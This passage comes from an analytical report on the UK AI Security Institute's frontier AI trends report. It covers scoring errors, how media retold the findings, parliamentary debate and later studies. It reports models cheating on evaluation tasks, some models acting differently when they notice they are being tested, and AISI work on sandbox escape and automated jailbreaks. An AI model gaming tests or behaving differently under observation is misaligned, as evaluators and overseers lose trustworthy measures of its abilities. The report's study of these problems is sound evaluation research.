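The effect on a trend depends on whether cheating becomes more common. If undetected cheating added five points to every model's score, it would raise the trend line without changing its slope. If early models never cheated successfully and later ones did, the slope would be too steep. AISI found no clear link between capability and the rate of attempted cheating, but all five models came out in 2026, so the finding is weak evidence about change since 2023. The same number of attempts could also produce more false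 successes as models get better at cheating.

Strict scoring can instead understate capability. If AISI counts a run as a failure because the model cheated, it may miss a task that the model could have solved honestly. The scoring choice can greatly change the result. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was more than 20 times as long when cheating counted as success.

### Changes in test conditions

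The incident of July 2026 changed how AISI runs its tests. Until then, it routinely gave agents open internet access on its cyber ranges so that they could download tools, as an attacker would. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access in each case. It has also been adding finer network controls to the ranges, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. An AISI blog post on 1 October described further security changes and the work that remained.

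Several of these changes could lower scores. An agent without internet access cannot look up the answer, which removes one way to cheat, but it also cannot fetch a tool it needs. A monitor may stop an action that would have led to an honest solution. If AISI compared a new model tested under the stricter rules with an older one tested under the previous rules, it would probably understate progress. Checking that tasks are solvable could overstate progress, because earlier models may have failed on faulty tasks that AISI has since repaired.

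AISI can measure these effects by rerunning an older model under the new rules. Suppose a model completed 40% of a range's steps with internet access and 34% when rerun without it, while its successor completes 50% without it. The published figures would show a gain of 10 points, but the gain under equal conditions would be 16 points. The narrow hacking tasks behind the main trend should need less correction, since AISI says it already had fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the ranges.

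### Whether the tests measure the right thing

All of these corrections assume that the tasks measure the ability AISI says they measure, a property researchers call construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that authors often don't address this and treat a good score on maths problems as mathematical ability.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how common this problem is. The team, which included AISI staff, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

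AISI does better than most on several of these points. It publishes standard errors and has tested selected protocols in a laboratory. It also compares some scores with those of human experts, while Bean and colleagues found human baselines in only 32.4% of the papers they reviewed. But AISI's hacking exercises and simulated networks are still artificial, and it acknowledges that real-world performance may differ because of delays, costs and the difficulty of fitting a model into existing systems.

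In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. Two good tests of reasoning should rank models similarly, and a reasoning test should agree less with a test of factual knowledge. They dropped eight benchmarks that had scoring problems or barely separated the models. Among the rest, reasoning tests often agreed with knowledge tests as closely as tests of the same ability agreed with each other.

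AISI found rapid improvement in every subject it tested. If much of that improvement comes from a single general ability, the trend lines for biology, chemistry and software partly measure the same growth. The growth would still be real, but AISI would have less evidence of separate advances in biology or chemistry than it appears to have.

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format ranked models similarly, and that sharing a format had about twice as strong an effect as testing the same concept. Benchmarks marked by a language model stood out most. AISI uses such markers for its science questions and its protocols, so gains on both could partly reflect models learning to write answers that automatic markers score highly. Hacking tasks avoid this problem because software checks whether the model found the flag.

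The study is a limited guide to AISI's charts because it compared models with one another rather than following scores over time, although its findings held for models released both before and after October 2024. It also left out tasks that take more than one exchange, so it cannot show whether hacking, software and self-replication tests measure separate abilities.

### Errors that could reverse a trend

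An error can make stagnation or decline look like growth only if it favours later models by more than the whole measured rise. Late checkpoints, low token caps and ceilings usually make growth look slower, so correcting them would usually steepen the line. Errors that exaggerate growth are more serious, and the table gives a deliberately pessimistic estimate of how much three of them could add to the apprentice-level hacking scores.

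| Error | Worst case | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in record scores | 30 equally able models, standard error of five points | 10 |
| Better scaffolds | AISI used the improved scaffold only for later models | 10 |
| Cheating | Every attempt at GPT-5.4's rate succeeded undetected and replaced a failure | 14 |

In the worst case, these three errors add up to 34 points, while the best score rose by at least 41 points by late 2025. Chance could explain the remaining seven points, so the errors and chance together could account for the December 2025 trend. That is very unlikely, because AISI reviewed the transcripts and few of the models were equally capable. By April 2026, the best score was above 85% under the same token cap, a rise of at least 76 points, which no plausible combination of these errors could produce.

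Findings that depend on a few tasks or a narrow margin are much easier to overturn. A single undetected instance of cheating could have produced the first success on an expert-level hacking task in 2025, and a different choice of image tasks could change whether models had outperformed the experts. The 40-fold rise in the time needed to break a model's safeguards is just as easy to overturn, because it relies on one attack on each of two systems.

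Even if the scores are correct, they may lack validity, because the ability they are supposed to represent could have barely changed. There is good evidence against this for hacking, since the models that did best on the short tasks in spring 2026 also completed whole simulated attacks that earlier models could not. The evidence is much weaker for laboratory work. Models had outperformed the experts on AISI's troubleshooting questions by mid-2024, but a year later access to leading models did not measurably help Active Site's novices complete the core laboratory tasks.

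## How the report was received and used

Most early responses to the trends report repeated its figures without examining how AISI had produced them. Ministers praised it, the technology industry's trade body summarised it, and journalists picked out a few striking numbers. Independent researchers have published little detailed criticism of it. Within a year, ministers and cyber security officials were relying on AISI's newer tests instead.

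### Reactions in December 2025

In the UK government's press release, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the report put "evidence, not speculation, at the heart of how we think about AI". Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, said that no government body had yet published stronger evidence on the pace of frontier AI. Her assessment is not independent, because she helped to run the institute that wrote the report. Her comparison with government bodies also excludes METR, which names each model in its public results.

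The trade association techUK responded on the day of publication with *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), a section-by-section summary with page references and no criticism. The summary leaves out two of the most quoted figures, the eight-month doubling time and the 40-fold rise in the effort needed for a jailbreak. AISI's report gave companies little to object to, since it did not show which company's model produced each test result and recommended no new rules.

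Vallance's BBC article, *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says*, led with the survey finding on emotional use, which the government had left out of its list of headlines, and then covered hacking, science and loss of control. Vallance came closest to criticism by pointing out that AISI had not considered short-term unemployment or the environmental impact of computing, which some people regard as serious and imminent threats. AISI explained that it studies effects closely linked to what models can do, not more diffuse economic or environmental ones. Two months later, AISI published a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks, which is relevant to jobs but does not measure unemployment.

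Two other outlets drew almost opposite conclusions about safeguards. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* led with the progress, though it used words such as "claims" and "supposedly" to distance itself from the findings. *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* (Werner, 2025), written for the AI auditing firm BABL AI, emphasized the danger instead.

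AISI's data support the first headline for some models and some kinds of request, but not the second, because AISI never measured capabilities and safeguards on a common scale. With a doubling time of eight months, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete grows about 1.7-fold in six months, while breaking the better-defended of the two models AISI compared took 40 times as long as breaking the other. These figures don't show that safeguards are far ahead, because one describes the difficulty of a task and the other an attacker's effort.

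Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, did describe a gap like the one in Werner's headline. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* quotes him as calling the gap between technological progress and effective safeguards "a critical challenge". He was judging the whole field, not reporting a result from AISI's tests.

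In August 2025, before the report appeared, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research organisation, called for laws that would require testing before release and let regulators define what "safe" means, according to the House of Lords Library. The report does not offer such a definition. AISI measured how capable models were without setting a level at which they would be too dangerous to release.

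### Qualifiers lost in retelling

Short summaries often changed the meaning of AISI's findings. Two more examples are *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, and *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025), from the technology site eWeek. The table compares six retellings with the report's wording.

| Subject | In the report | In the retelling | What changed |
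|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking tasks | Typically need "10+ years of experience" | UK government: "up to 10 years" | A minimum became a maximum |
| Time to find a jailbreak | 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart | MLex: 40 times longer "than two years ago" | One pair of models became all models, and six months became two years |
| Scientific knowledge | Models far surpass PhD-level experts on "some domain-specific expertise" | AI Security Institute, in its own summary: "far surpassed PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology" | "Some" disappeared |
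| Length of hacking tasks | Doubles roughly every eight months, "as an estimated upper bound" | Vallance: ability to find and exploit flaws in some cases "doubling every eight months" | The bound disappeared, and task length became ability |
| Emotional use of AI | 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year | eWeek: 33% "Now Use AI for Therapy" | Any use in a year became current use, and support or company became therapy |
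| Scaffolds | "It's possible that scaffolding remains a key factor" in progress | techUK: scaffolds "remain a key factor" | A possibility became a finding |

The government's phrase "up to 10 years" of experience would include a first-year apprentice, but AISI's expert level starts at ten years. Computer Weekly repeated the government's mistake.

MLex exaggerates the progress by applying the 40-fold figure to every model AISI tested, but understates its pace by spreading the change over two years. A steady 40-fold rise over two years would be only a 2.5-fold rise every six months.

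Omitting the words "upper bound" from the eight-month doubling time made progress look slower, because those words allowed for a shorter doubling time, such as the one the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated two months later. AISI's own executive summary also omits them, and states that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". The word "performance" is misleading because doubling a model's time horizon does not double its success rate. In METR's formula with β set to 1, an increase in time horizon from one hour to two raises the success rate on one-hour tasks from 50% to 67%.

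AISI also wrote the heading about PhD-level expertise, and in the paragraph beneath it said that chemistry was still "fast catching up". MLex kept the qualifier in a single sentence, writing that models surpassed experts "in aspects of" the two subjects.

eWeek added that the survey exposed "a hidden mental health crisis". AISI had reported how often people used AI and for what kinds of company or support, and only 8% did so weekly. Those figures are not evidence of a crisis. AISI contributed a smaller inflation of its own, since its executive summary gives the proportion as "over a third", which is compatible with 33% only because of rounding.

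AISI had reported that novices using an AI model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". The government's press release described this as work "that would previously have been out of reach", although AISI had published no result for novices without a model. Following the press release, Computer Weekly wrote that AI was bringing higher-level laboratory expertise within reach of laypeople.

The government also wrote that no model in AISI's tests "showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour". AISI had said only that it had no evidence of models spontaneously replicating themselves or deliberately underperforming. It had seen a few models notice that they were being tested and act differently without being told to. techUK and Computer Weekly used the government's broader claim, and techUK presented it as a finding of the report. Journalists who worked from the press release therefore repeated errors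 they could have avoided by reading the report's executive summary.

### Use in Parliament

In a written parliamentary answer dated 17 December 2025, quoted by the Lords Library, Narayan said that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". AISI used almost the same words in its report, published the next day.

The Library then cited the report in its briefing for a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026 about keeping advanced AI controllable. The briefing quoted AISI's finding that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. It was more careful than most press coverage, because it kept the word "some" and added that nobody knew how quickly these abilities would advance or whether models would use them.

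No speaker named the report in the debate, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. Lord Fairfax, who had secured the debate, and several others relied on warnings from the head of MI5 and from AI company executives. Lord Leong, answering for the government, said that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that its findings were strengthening safeguards, but he gave no growth rates.

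Several peers wanted AISI to have a different role. Baroness Kidron asked for the institute to have more autonomy and power, and Lord Clement-Jones wanted binding legislation instead of voluntary arrangements. Baroness Harding commented most directly on the kind of work in the report, saying that AISI was doing good scientific work on what models currently do, but that nobody was deciding what they should do. She proposed the Warnock inquiry of 1982–84 as a model for making that decision. The inquiry settled British rules on human embryo research, including a 14-day limit that has lasted 40 years.

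Lord Leong replied that most AI should be regulated at the point of use and that a single bill covering everything would be very difficult. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had told a Commons committee much the same on 3 December, two weeks before AISI published the report. The government had promised that the findings would inform policy, but its position on legislation was the same after publication as before.

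Ministers became more open about individual models during 2026. In January, Narayan declined to discuss which companies gave AISI early access. On 16 June, in the Lords exchange *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, a minister volunteered that AISI was among a handful of organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. When Narayan gave MPs a growth rate for hacking in September, he used the newer doubling time of five months rather than the report's eight.

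### Use by other experts and officials

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, came out in February. It covers evidence published before December 2025, so the trends report appeared too late to fall within its scope. The review has its own chart comparing the best scores so far on biology and chemistry tests with experts' performance, but the data come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

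The review concludes that models "match or exceed" experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. This supports the direction of AISI's finding with different data, although that data came from developers reporting on their own products. The review's conclusion is more cautious than AISI's "far surpassed". It also gives more prominence to the "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world.

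The UK government said that the National Cyber Security Centre worked closely with AISI to monitor cyber security developments and address threats. In spring 2026 the two bodies shared work on how defenders could use advanced AI. The Centre's strongest warning, in December 2026, followed AISI's test of two OpenAI models on a simulated network, not the trends report. Advice to install updates within hours needs evidence of what attackers can do now, which a chart ending in 2025 does not provide.

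Researchers and journalists have also cited and covered AISI's later work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a November paper on Anthropic's programme for securing critical software, lists AISI's report on Claude Mythos Preview and its July study of open-weight models among its references. In August, Semafor covered the July study in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), which used a name the institute had dropped 18 months earlier. AISI had measured only hacking, as the article's first sentence makes clear, although the headline suggests that open-weight models were catching up in general.

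### The promise of regular editions

AISI wrote that it aimed to publish "regular editions", and the government described the report as "now becoming a regular publication", but neither said how often. No second edition had appeared by early December 2026, although an annual one would not be due until 18 December.

AISI has instead published separate studies, which update the report unevenly:

| Subject in the 2025 report | Later work by AISI | What is still missing |
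|---|---|---|
| Length of hacking tasks | New doubling times, May 2026 | Reliable time horizons for the newest models |
| Simulated networks | Results for named models, March to December 2026 | One scale that covers every network |
| Jailbreaks | An automated way to create universal jailbreaks, February 2026 | A repeat of the 40-fold comparison under the same conditions |
| Biology and chemistry | Two studies of specialised biological models and tools, October 2026 | New scores against PhD-level experts |
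| Self-replication | A test of escaping from sandboxes, March 2026 | New scores on the original tasks |
| Open-weight models | The lag in hacking, July 2026 | The lag in other subjects from AISI's own tests |
| Emotional use | Studies of flattery and of whether chatbots admit to being AI | A repeat of the national survey |

Some of these studies answer questions the report left open. In October 2026, for example, AISI found that removing harmful material from training data worked as a safeguard for open-weight protein models without removing too much else, but that further training might undo it. The automated jailbreaks make the report's main measure of safeguards, hours of expert effort, less useful once software can do much of the searching.

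Separate studies reach readers sooner than the report and often name the models they test. Within months, AISI published new results on hacking, the area where the report has gone out of date fastest. But it has published no newer figure for biology, so its results don't show how quickly models have improved there since 2025. That would require a new edition of the report or a fresh run of the same questions.
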